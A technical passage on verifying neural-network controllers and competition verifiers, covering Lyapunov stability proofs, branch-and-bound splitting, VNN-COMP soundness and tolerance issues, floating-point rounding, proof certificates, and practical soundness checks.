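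Yang and colleagues also verified controllers that cannot observe the full state. In one case, the drone receives only distance readings from a lidar sensor. Each reading depends on the drone's height divided by the cosine of an angle. A second network, called an observer, estimates the state from the readings. The verifier must allow for errors in that estimate, so its inputs are the four values of the true state and an error for each one.

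### Why verifiers split the inputs

Halving all six input ranges of the 2D quadrotor once produces 64 boxes, which a GPU can handle easily. A smaller box narrows the range of every quantity in the graph, whereas GenBaB's neuron splits leave the other pre-activation intervals unchanged. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* that Yang and colleagues set α,β-CROWN to split the state and not the activations. Success on these problems is therefore evidence that a tool can bound sines and products well, but not that it can split them well.

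However, the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each input's range into 32 pieces gives about 1,000 boxes with two inputs, a billion with six and a trillion with eight. Branch-and-bound avoids many of these by splitting only where the bound is too loose, but the number of inputs still limits what it can verify in practice.

### The margin disappears at the equilibrium

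At the equilibrium, V(x) and V(x′) are both zero, so the decrease condition holds with no margin, which makes it awkward to verify. For example, let x′ = 0.9x, V(x) = x² and κ = 0.1. The verifier must show that 0.9x² − 0.81x² ≥ 0, which is true because the left side equals 0.09x².

Suppose the verifier bounds the two squares separately on an interval from 0 to w, using a tangent as the lower bound for 0.9x² and the chord 0.81wx as the upper bound for 0.81x². If the tangent touches the curve anywhere other than 0, it is negative at x = 0 and the proof fails there. If it touches at 0, it is the constant 0, so the lower bound on the difference is −0.81wx, which is negative for every positive x. The proof fails however small w is, so halving the interval leaves the same problem on the half that contains 0.

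Away from the equilibrium, the proof works if the intervals are small enough. An interval that starts at distance a from the equilibrium can be at most about 0.9a wide, so the intervals shrink towards the equilibrium and never reach it.

Yang and colleagues changed α,β-CROWN's splitting rule to favour cuts exactly at the equilibrium. This suits their other form of V, which is built from absolute values. In the one-dimensional example V(x) = |x|, any linear upper bound over an interval that straddles zero is positive at the equilibrium, so the bound fails there. After a cut at zero, |x| is linear on each side, and the verifier can prove the decrease exactly.

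Another solution is to exclude a small region around the equilibrium from the proof. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, say that earlier work, including that of Yang and colleagues, excluded a rectangle. Such a proof does not show what happens inside the rectangle. Li and colleagues instead exclude a small sublevel set, V(x) ≤ c₁, and prove that V decreases where its value is between c₁ and a larger threshold c₂. If the system also cannot leave through the sides of the box, every trajectory that starts in the larger set, V(x) ≤ c₂, reaches the smaller one in finite time and stays there.

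This is slightly weaker than convergence to the exact equilibrium. The difference is usually unimportant in practice, because the excluded set took up less than 0.1% of the certified region in Li and colleagues' examples. A user should still check that the set is small enough for the application, especially if the system must settle at a precise position.

### Verification times in discrete time

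Yang and colleagues first compared α,β-CROWN with an earlier system, DITL, on the networks DITL had trained. DITL verifies with mixed-integer programming (MIP), a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. On a cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds and DITL took 448. On PVTOL, a model of an aircraft that takes off vertically, the times were 217 and 1,935 seconds. The times differed little on two systems with only two inputs, partly because α,β-CROWN takes several seconds to start.

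Besides being slower, MIP solvers need piecewise linear equations of motion, so the user must approximate the sines and products before the proof starts. Yang and colleagues found that DITL's code skipped part of the PVTOL region. They ran both tools on the same incomplete region to keep the timing fair, so neither PVTOL time is for a full stability proof.

Their own controllers took much longer to verify, at 1.1 hours for the 2D quadrotor and 8.9 hours for the version with lidar. They had trained these networks on counterexamples, which are states where V failed to decrease. Such training can remove every violation an attack can find and still leave a network that is hard to bound.

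CT-BaB, the method of Shi, Li and colleagues, trains on the verifier's bounds instead. It divides the box into smaller boxes, computes a guaranteed bound on the violation in each, and adjusts the networks to reduce that bound. After each pass through the data, it halves the boxes where it still cannot rule out a violation. After training, α,β-CROWN loads the resulting boxes and continues splitting them.

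The table compares the two methods on the same systems. "Region" is the volume of the certified region of attraction. The last column, calculated from the published sizes, shows how much of the box B that region fills.

| System | Inputs | Time, Yang and colleagues | Time, CT-BaB | Region, Yang and colleagues | Region, CT-BaB | Share of box, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 239 | 505 | 88% |
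| Path tracking | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 18.3 | 20.8 | 58% |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 6.3 | 12.2 | 52% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | 2.7 s | – | 1.35 | 8% |
| PVTOL | 6 | – | 16 s | – | 47 | 0.9% |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 3.3 | 54 | 1.0% |
| 2D quadrotor, lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |

CT-BaB cut the verification time for the 2D quadrotor from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds and certified a region 16 times larger. Verification is faster partly because CT-BaB moves work into training, which took 1.5 hours, compared with about eight minutes for the older method. The total time therefore rose slightly, from 1.24 to 1.51 hours. With lidar, the total fell from 9.0 to 2.8 hours.

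Loading the training boxes matters most on the hardest system. α,β-CROWN finished the lidar version in 0.8 hours with them, but had not finished after 12 hours without them. The 0.8-hour run examined about 2.7 billion more subproblems, nearly a million per second. This rate is possible because the networks are small, with eight neurons in each hidden layer of the controller.

The last column shows that the guarantees are modest on larger systems. On the lidar version, the certified region fills about a thousandth of the box, and the box allows only small movements. A designer should therefore check whether the region contains the states the machine will reach in use, because even a large improvement over an earlier method can leave most of them out.

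### Continuous time and SMT solvers

Li and colleagues verify controllers in continuous time, where the system moves smoothly and not in steps. The decrease condition becomes

∇V(x) · f(x) < 0,

where f(x) is the velocity of the state and ∇V(x) is the gradient of V. Their networks also contain smooth activations: the controller ends in a tanh, which keeps the command within its limits, and V ends in a sigmoid.

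The gradient of V contains the derivatives of these activations, so the verifier has to bound them too. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², a bell-shaped curve. α,β-CROWN could already bound it by treating it as a tanh followed by a square, but the bounds were loose. Li and colleagues derived linear bounds for the curve directly, using chords and tangents like those CROWN uses for tanh.

Yang and colleagues found the best thresholds by bisection, running the verifier again for each new value of ρ. Li and colleagues avoided repeating the whole proof by searching for counterexamples during branch-and-bound and raising c₁ or lowering c₂ to exclude any they found. The finished subproblems stay valid because a smaller range of V only removes states from the problem.

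The comparison is with dReal, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. SMT solvers combine logical search with reasoning about arithmetic, and dReal accepts sines and exponentials directly.

| System | Inputs | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s | about 10,000 |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.0 s | 120 |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s | 410 |
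| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.9 s | 430 |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 114 s | 3.8 s | 30 |
| Path tracking, small torque | 2 | 142 s | 3.7 s | 39 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | no answer | 76,443 s | – |

Li and colleagues describe the speed-up as 40 to 10,000 times, but by their own times the low end is 30. The more important result is that α,β-CROWN needed about four seconds for each two-input system but 21 hours for the cart-pole, which has four inputs.

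CT-BaB's cart-pole proof took 2.7 seconds, but it is very different from the proof by Li and colleagues, which covers a region more than 200 times larger and is in continuous time, so it has to multiply gradients by velocities. Li and colleagues also trained on counterexamples, without the saved boxes that CT-BaB uses. They name the large number of multiplications as the main obstacle to verifying larger systems.

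Most of the paper's results with six inputs are not proofs. For PVTOL, the 2D quadrotor and a ducted fan, the evidence is that an adversarial attack found no violation in the claimed regions. For a 3D quadrotor with 12 inputs, long attacks still found violations, and the evidence is that more than a million simulated flights all converged. The paper's largest improvement, a region about 150,000 times the size of that in earlier work, is for the 2D quadrotor, so it is supported by an unsuccessful attack rather than a proof.

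They did prove one property of the 2D quadrotor. They checked only a very thin shell where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001, rather than the whole region. V falls everywhere in the shell, so a drone that starts in the region it encloses can never get out. The proof took 209,504 seconds (2.4 days) and does not show that the drone settles at the equilibrium.

### The LSNC benchmark

The α,β-CROWN team turned the 2D quadrotor into a competition benchmark, LSNC, in 2024. It has two models, one with the full state as input and one with an observer. These are apparently the models Yang and colleagues trained. According to Brix and colleagues, each model has 20 instances, with time limits of 100 seconds for the first model and 200 for the second.

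Each instance covers a randomly placed part of the original box. For the full-state model, which has six inputs, the designers multiplied every side of the box by 0.5, so an instance covers 1/64 of the volume. For the other model, which has eight inputs, they multiplied every side by 0.3, so an instance covers about 1/15,000 of the volume and all 20 instances together cover at most 0.13%.

Only two of the eight teams entered LSNC. Zhou and colleagues report in *Clip-and-Verify* that α,β-CROWN verified all 40 instances and PyRAT verified 15. PyRAT's 15 proofs show that it could also enclose the drone's equations.

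α,β-CROWN completed the 40 proofs in 115 seconds, or about three seconds each. The benchmark was therefore already easy for the team that designed it, although full proofs for the two controllers had taken 1.1 and 8.9 hours.

### Clip-and-Verify

LSNC was also one of the tests for Clip-and-Verify, a technique α,β-CROWN's team added in 2025. It uses information that branch-and-bound normally discards. When the verifier bounds the score h over a box, it obtains a linear formula that lies below h. If the formula is negative somewhere in the box, the usual method splits the whole box, even though the formula may be positive over most of it and that part needs no more work.

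Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, range over [0, 1] and the verifier finds h ≥ x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5. The property can fail only where x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 0.5. There, x₁ is at most 0.5 and x₂ is at most 0.25, so the verifier can shrink the box to an eighth of its area. Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. A simple formula gives the new limits, and the smaller box also narrows the intervals of hidden neurons.

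The remaining region is really a triangle, and complete clipping uses its exact shape. Take a hidden neuron with input z = x₁ + x₂. Its upper bound is 2 on the original box and 0.75 on the smaller one. Complete clipping adds a multiple β of the condition:

z ≤ x₁ + x₂ + β(0.5 − x₁ − 2x₂).

This holds throughout the triangle for any β ≥ 0. With β = 1, the right side becomes 0.5 − x₂, so z is at most 0.5. The best β is always zero or a value at which one of the coefficients vanishes, so the verifier only has to sort and check a short list of values. With several conditions, it improves one multiplier at a time. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when stopped after ten steps.

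The results on LSNC were as follows. "Reordering" means that the verifier splits a box first and then clips each half separately.

| Method | Verified (of 40) | Subproblems | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN without clipping | 40 | 142.3 million | 115 s |
| Relaxed clipping | 40 | 92.4 million | 99 s |
| Relaxed clipping with reordering | 40 | 66.4 million | 98 s |
| Complete clipping | 40 | 5.3 million | 84 s |

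Complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only 27%, because each subproblem took about 20 times as long. α,β-CROWN had already solved everything, so clipping could not add any proofs. On NN4Sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but increased the running time by 80%. It is therefore better to try relaxed clipping first and to measure the running time as well as the number of subproblems.

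The benefit of clipping is clearer on problems that α,β-CROWN could not finish without it. Zhou and colleagues tested two harder 2D quadrotor tasks with a three-day limit, and both timed out without clipping. Relaxed clipping solved the first in 209,504 seconds (58 hours) and complete clipping solved it in 78,818 seconds (22 hours). The second task has a larger region, and only complete clipping solved it, taking 29 hours.

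Li and colleagues also report 209,504 seconds for their thin shell. The two groups share members, so this is probably the same run. If so, the first task proves only that the drone stays inside a region, although Zhou and colleagues describe these tasks as proofs of stability.

### Replacing the equations of motion with a ReLU network

In 2025 and 2026, the competition used LSNC-ReLU, a version in which a ReLU network approximates the drone's equations. α,β-CROWN reportedly solved all 80 instances in 2025 and was the only tool with a result. The 2024 results are therefore still the competition's only results for the version of this problem that contains sines and products.

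A proof for LSNC-ReLU covers the imitation, and applies to the original equations only if the difference between the two is small compared with the margin by which V decreases. Suppose V(x) = |x| and the imitation gives x′ = 0.9x, so that V falls by 0.1|x| per step. If the true next state can differ by up to 0.001, V is certain to fall only where 0.1|x| > 0.001, or |x| > 0.01. The proof then guarantees that the system gets to within about 0.01 of the equilibrium, but not that it gets any closer.

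Using such a proof requires a guaranteed limit on the imitation's error over the whole region. Testing the imitation on sample states is not enough, for the same reason that testing a controller is not. Proving the limit requires comparing a ReLU network with sines and products, so this step still involves smooth operations, but not the controller or V.

The original LSNC also approximates the drone's continuous motion in discrete steps. Shi, Li and colleagues use steps of 0.01 seconds for both 2D quadrotors. Their proofs apply to this stepped model, and extending them to a real drone requires limits on the error of each step and on errors in the assumed mass and other constants. Li and colleagues' continuous-time proofs avoid the stepping error but not the errors in the constants.

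### Following a controller over time

ARCH-COMP, a separate competition for verifying control systems, includes controllers with tanh and sigmoid activations. Its tools use reachability analysis. They start with a set of possible states, enclose all the states the system could reach after a short time, and repeat this up to a fixed end time. CORA and NNV can analyse controllers this way. A typical property to verify is that a car keeps a safe distance from the one ahead for the whole period.

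This approach needs no Lyapunov function, so it can check a controller that was trained without one. However, the enclosure tends to grow with every step, and the guarantee covers only the period analysed. A Lyapunov proof requires checking only one step, or one instant in continuous time, and its guarantee lasts indefinitely. Reachability analysis therefore suits a manoeuvre with a clear end, such as a landing, while a Lyapunov proof is better for a system that has to stay stable for as long as it runs.

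## Checking that a reported proof is sound

A verifier that reports a proof usually outputs only the word "verified", without evidence the user can check. VNN-COMP accepts that answer unless another tool refutes it, so an unjustified answer goes unnoticed if the property is true, or if it is false and nobody finds a counterexample.

You can sometimes find an error by counting. For the MNIST sigmoid 9×100 network, Shi and colleagues list an earlier result in which Marabou verified 96 of 100 images. The attack upper bound is 92, so at least four of Marabou's answers are wrong, unless the two counts refer to different images or different values of ε. There could be more errors, because 30 of the properties that survived the attack remain undecided.

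### Answers based on sampling

SobolBox reports "verified" without proving that the property holds. It spreads sample inputs evenly over the allowed region, runs an optimiser from the most promising ones, and compares the range of outputs it finds with the property. That range always lies inside the true range, so if the lowest score found is 0.2, the true minimum may still be negative. Linear bounds instead give a range that contains the true one. In Ladner and colleagues, the developer describes SobolBox's "verified" answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

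In 2025, SobolBox reported 54 of the 69 power-flow properties as verified and received no penalty. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved 58 of the properties and falsified five, leaving six undecided, so at least 48 of SobolBox's 54 answers match one of α,β-CROWN's proofs. SobolBox came second on the benchmark, ahead of PyRAT, which proved 36 properties, but a correct guess earns the same score as a proof.

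The same method did badly where other tools could find counterexamples. SobolBox received 33 penalties in 2025 on SAT ReLU, a benchmark built from logic puzzles with known answers. On cGAN, it received no penalties in 2025 and two in 2026.

### NNV's probabilistic mode

NNV's probabilistic mode is based on conformal prediction, a statistical method. In its simplest form, the method draws n random inputs and records the lowest score. The chance that one more random input scores lower is at most 1/(n + 1), so with 9,999 samples it is at most one in 10,000.

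Random sampling is a poor test of robustness, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Suppose an image breaks the property only if 100 particular pixel values are all in the upper half of their ranges. A random image meets that condition with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so sampling would almost certainly never find a counterexample, while an attack that follows the network's gradients might find one in seconds.

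A tool's score can depend heavily on the checking procedure. On CIFAR-100 in 2025, NNV reported 190 of the 200 properties as verified and came first with a score of 100. When the organisers checked counterexamples with a tolerance of one millionth, 19 of those answers became errors and NNV's score fell to zero.

The team does not say in its description which mode it used for each benchmark, but the CIFAR-100 result suggests the probabilistic one. α,β-CROWN proved only 100 of the properties and found counterexamples for 29. A correctly implemented star-set analysis could not have verified false properties, and it would have been hard to run on networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. A bug in the star-set code could also explain the result.

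The evidence is weaker for YOLO, where NNV reported 71 of 72 properties as verified. The team says the probabilistic mode scales better to large inputs, and YOLO's input has 8,112 dimensions. But no tool found a counterexample on YOLO, so none of NNV's results there is known to be wrong. The scripts the team submitted for the competition should settle the question for both benchmarks. Until someone checks them, neither result is good evidence of NNV's ability to prove properties.

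### How a millionth changed the 2025 results

Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one with a tolerance of 0.000001. Wu noted that only fifth and sixth place swapped in the overall ranking. Some individual results changed far more. The table lists every benchmark in the regular track on which a tool lost credit for "verified" answers.

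| Tool | Benchmark | Credited, no tolerance | Credited, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | safeNLP | 795 | 413 |
| NNV | CIFAR-100 | 190 | 171 |
| CORA | SoundnessBench | 18 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | SoundnessBench | 12 | 0 |
| PyRAT | MetaRoom | 97 | 95 |

When they applied no tolerance, the organisers sometimes gave credit for contradictory answers. On CIFAR-100, NNV's 190 "verified" answers and α,β-CROWN's 29 counterexamples total 219, but the benchmark has only 200 instances, so the organisers gave points for both answers on at least 19 of them.

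Rounding in stored numbers is a likely contributor. Attacks often push an input to the edge of its allowed range. If the upper limit is 0.1, the nearest 32-bit floating-point number is about 0.1000000015, which is slightly too large. A strict check rejects that input even if the network clearly misclassifies it, whereas a check with a small tolerance accepts it.

A tolerance can also cause a correct proof to be marked wrong, because it makes the allowed region slightly larger. This could explain PyRAT's two lost answers. PyRAT ran on a CPU in 2025, and its developers guarantee protection against rounding errors on CPUs. MetaRoom allows only tiny camera movements, so even a tolerance of a millionth might matter. The totals do not show whether PyRAT's proofs or the counterexamples were wrong.

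All four benchmarks in the table contain only ReLU networks. The results on dist-shift, cGAN, NN4Sys, ml4acopf, ViT and YOLO were the same with and without the tolerance. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody has found a counterexample on NN4Sys, ViT or YOLO.

### Why ViT cannot expose errors

ViT's designers removed the images that their attack could break, leaving few false properties on which an unsound tool could lose points. A program that printed "verified" for all 200 instances without analyzing the network would probably score the full 2,000 points. On CIFAR-100, where about 18% of the instances have counterexamples, the same program would earn 1,640 points for the 164 true properties and lose 5,400 for the other 36.

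The same caution applies to ACT's 200 reported proofs on ViT. On dist-shift, which does have known counterexamples, ACT earned points for all 64 true properties and was penalized on seven of the eight false ones. A tool that answered "verified" almost every time would get the same result. Invalid counterexamples could also explain the seven penalties, so the pattern is suspicious but doesn't prove a fault.

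### SoundnessBench

SoundnessBench is meant to catch false proofs. Its instances contain planted counterexamples designed to be hard for standard attacks to find. Any tool that reports such an instance as verified is therefore wrong, even if every standard attack fails.

A simple function can have a counterexample that is hard to find. Suppose h equals 1 everywhere except in a narrow dip, where it falls below zero, and the dip covers 0.2% of the range of each of ten inputs. The dip takes up about 10⁻²⁷ of the input region. Outside it the function is flat, so an attack has no slope to follow. A sound verifier's lower bound must be no higher than the bottom of the dip, even if the verifier never finds the dip.

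The idea comes from *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) by Xingjian Zhou and others, which includes vision transformers among its models. The competition versions use only ReLU networks, so a good result there is not evidence that a tool's code for sigmoid, sine or softmax is correct. That code needs its own bounding formulas, which can contain bugs.

In 2025, all 50 properties in the benchmark were false. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 but reported 12 other properties as verified, and CORA found none and reported 18 properties as verified. With no tolerance, these 30 incorrect "verified" answers earned points, even though the benchmark's description states that every property is false. Kaulen and colleagues suggest using known answers as the ground truth in future competitions.

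The 2026 version has 60 instances and includes some properties that appear to be true, since five tools each proved 14. CORA received no penalties this time, while NeuralSAT received eight using the same version of its code as the year before.

α,β-CROWN received one penalty, but this was not for a false proof. No other tool answered that instance, and the organisers list its true result as unknown. A "verified" answer would have counted as correct, so the penalty must be for an invalid counterexample. The penalty column in the results mixes the two kinds of error, and only the instance tables can help to separate them.

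### Rounding errors in smooth operations

A proof usually treats a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round almost every result. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. As a result, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. GPUs and CPUs add long lists of numbers in different orders, which is one reason the same input can give different outputs on different machines.

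This problem affects every network, but smooth operations add others. The common standard for computer arithmetic specifies exactly how to round the result of an addition, multiplication or division. It only recommends correct rounding for functions such as the exponential and sine, so two software libraries can return slightly different values for the same input.

Each function also has its own weak spots:

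- **Sigmoid** never reaches 1, but a 32-bit calculation returns exactly 1 for inputs above about 17. The true value at 17 is about 0.99999996. If a verifier draws its lower line through the computed point, the line is above the true curve there and the relaxation is invalid.
- **The exponential** magnifies errors in its input. Storing a number near 50 in 32 bits can shift it by 0.000002, which changes its exponential by about 0.0002%, some 30 times the usual rounding error. Above about 88.7 the result is too large for a 32-bit number.
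- **Sine** loses accuracy for large inputs. Near 10,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart, so rounding the input can change the sine by up to 0.0005. Inputs this large are unusual in the benchmarks, where sine mostly acts on angles.

CROWN's binary search for a tangent point can also produce an invalid bound. If the search for the upper line of a tanh stops slightly too close to zero, the tangent there is too steep and passes below the curve at the left end of the interval. A careful implementation stops slightly farther from zero than the exact point, where the line is slightly looser but still valid.

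Most of these errors are far smaller than the margin of a typical robustness property. They matter more when a proof narrowly succeeds or when later layers multiply them by large weights. Lyapunov proofs are especially vulnerable to them because the margin shrinks to zero at the equilibrium.

Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up ensures that the computed range always contains the true one. Using 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers is easier and makes each rounding error about 500 million times smaller, but it does not guarantee a correct result. α,β-CROWN supports both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. PyRAT's guarantee may not cover its 2026 results, because the team ran it on a GPU machine that year.

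### The 2026 rule for counterexamples

Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter procedure for 2026. The organisers run each submitted input on a CPU with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. They then check the input limits and the output limits separately.

| Input within its limits? | Does the output break the property? | Points | Refutes other tools' proofs? |
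|---|---|---|---|
| yes, exactly | yes, exactly | 10 | yes |
| yes, exactly | only if a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed | 10 | no |
| yes, exactly | no, even with the tolerance | −150 | no |
| no | any | −150 | no |

The rule protects a correct proof from a counterexample that works only for a relaxed version of the property, but it also lets some false proofs go unpenalized. If the network breaks a property by less than 0.0001, rounding may leave every counterexample in the second row, and a tool that reported the property as verified keeps its points. The two contradictory answers can then both earn credit.

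The stricter input check may explain why NeuralSAT's penalties on safeNLP rose from none in 2025 to 86 in 2026, even though its code had not changed. Most of these penalties were probably for counterexamples slightly outside the input limits. Penalties of that kind would not show whether its proofs are sound.

Always using the same software makes the verdicts reproducible, but ONNX Runtime also rounds its calculations. When a property's minimum is extremely close to zero, a proof about real numbers and a counterexample found by running the network with rounding can both be correct.

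### Proof certificates

A certificate would let a user check a proof without trusting the verifier. It records enough of the argument for a small, separate program to confirm each step. The function h(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) + 0.5, for x between −1 and 1, shows what this involves for a smooth network. A certificate that h is positive needs only two lines:

tanh(z) ≥ 0.420z − 0.342 for z in [−2, 2], and

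tanh(z) ≤ 0.816z + 0.055 for z in [−1, 1].

Substituting z = 2x in the first and z = x in the second gives h(x) ≥ 0.024x + 0.103, which is at least 0.079. The checker can do this arithmetic exactly with fractions. It must also confirm that the two lines enclose the curve, which is harder for smooth operations than for ReLU. For ReLU, the checker can confirm this exactly by comparing each line with the function at a few points. Tanh values are mostly irrational, so the checker needs guaranteed bounds on them. Here each line stays at least 0.0002 from the curve, so four or five correct digits are enough.

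With branch-and-bound, the certificate also has to list the subproblems and show that together they cover the original region. Even at 100 bytes per subproblem, the certificate for a search with a billion subproblems would take up 100 GB.

Research on certificates for neural network verifiers is growing, but VNN-COMP does not require them. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs of "verified" answers as a longer-term goal. It is unclear whether any current tool can produce a complete certificate for a network with sigmoid, sine or softmax, so people verifying these networks have to rely on tests.

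### Checks a user can run

1. **Confirm that the tool is attempting a proof.** Look in the settings and logs for sampling or probabilistic modes, and switch them off. Treat a "verified" answer from SobolBox as a failed search for a counterexample.

2. **Attack the property with a separate program.** Use many random starting points and more time than the verifier's own attack had. Run the network in the software and on the hardware that it will use in practice. One valid counterexample settles the matter.

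3. **Give the verifier a property that is certainly false.** Suppose the lowest score that the attack found is 0.213. Ask the verifier to prove that h is always above 0.214. Switch off its built-in attack first, or it may find the counterexample before its bounding code runs. A sound tool will never report this property as verified. Repeat the test on many inputs, and keep the threshold close to the lowest known score, because a small error in the bounds will not show up otherwise.

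4. **Compare the intervals with real values.** Save the pre-activation intervals that the verifier computes before any splitting, then run thousands of allowed inputs through the network. Every hidden value should lie within its interval, apart from tiny rounding differences. A value clearly outside points to a bug and shows which layer to inspect. ACT's developers have built a similar check into their tool.

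5. **Ask for a larger margin.** Prove h > 0.001 instead of h > 0, and use 64-bit arithmetic if the tool allows it. If the proof fails with the larger margin, rounding errors deserve a closer look. The right margin depends on the scale of the outputs.

6. **Repeat important proofs with an unrelated tool.** SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN use the same library to compute bounds, so a bug there could affect both. PyRAT on a CPU is a better second opinion because it uses zonotopes and protects against rounding. If it cannot prove the whole property, try a smaller input region, where a disagreement between the tools would still reveal an error.
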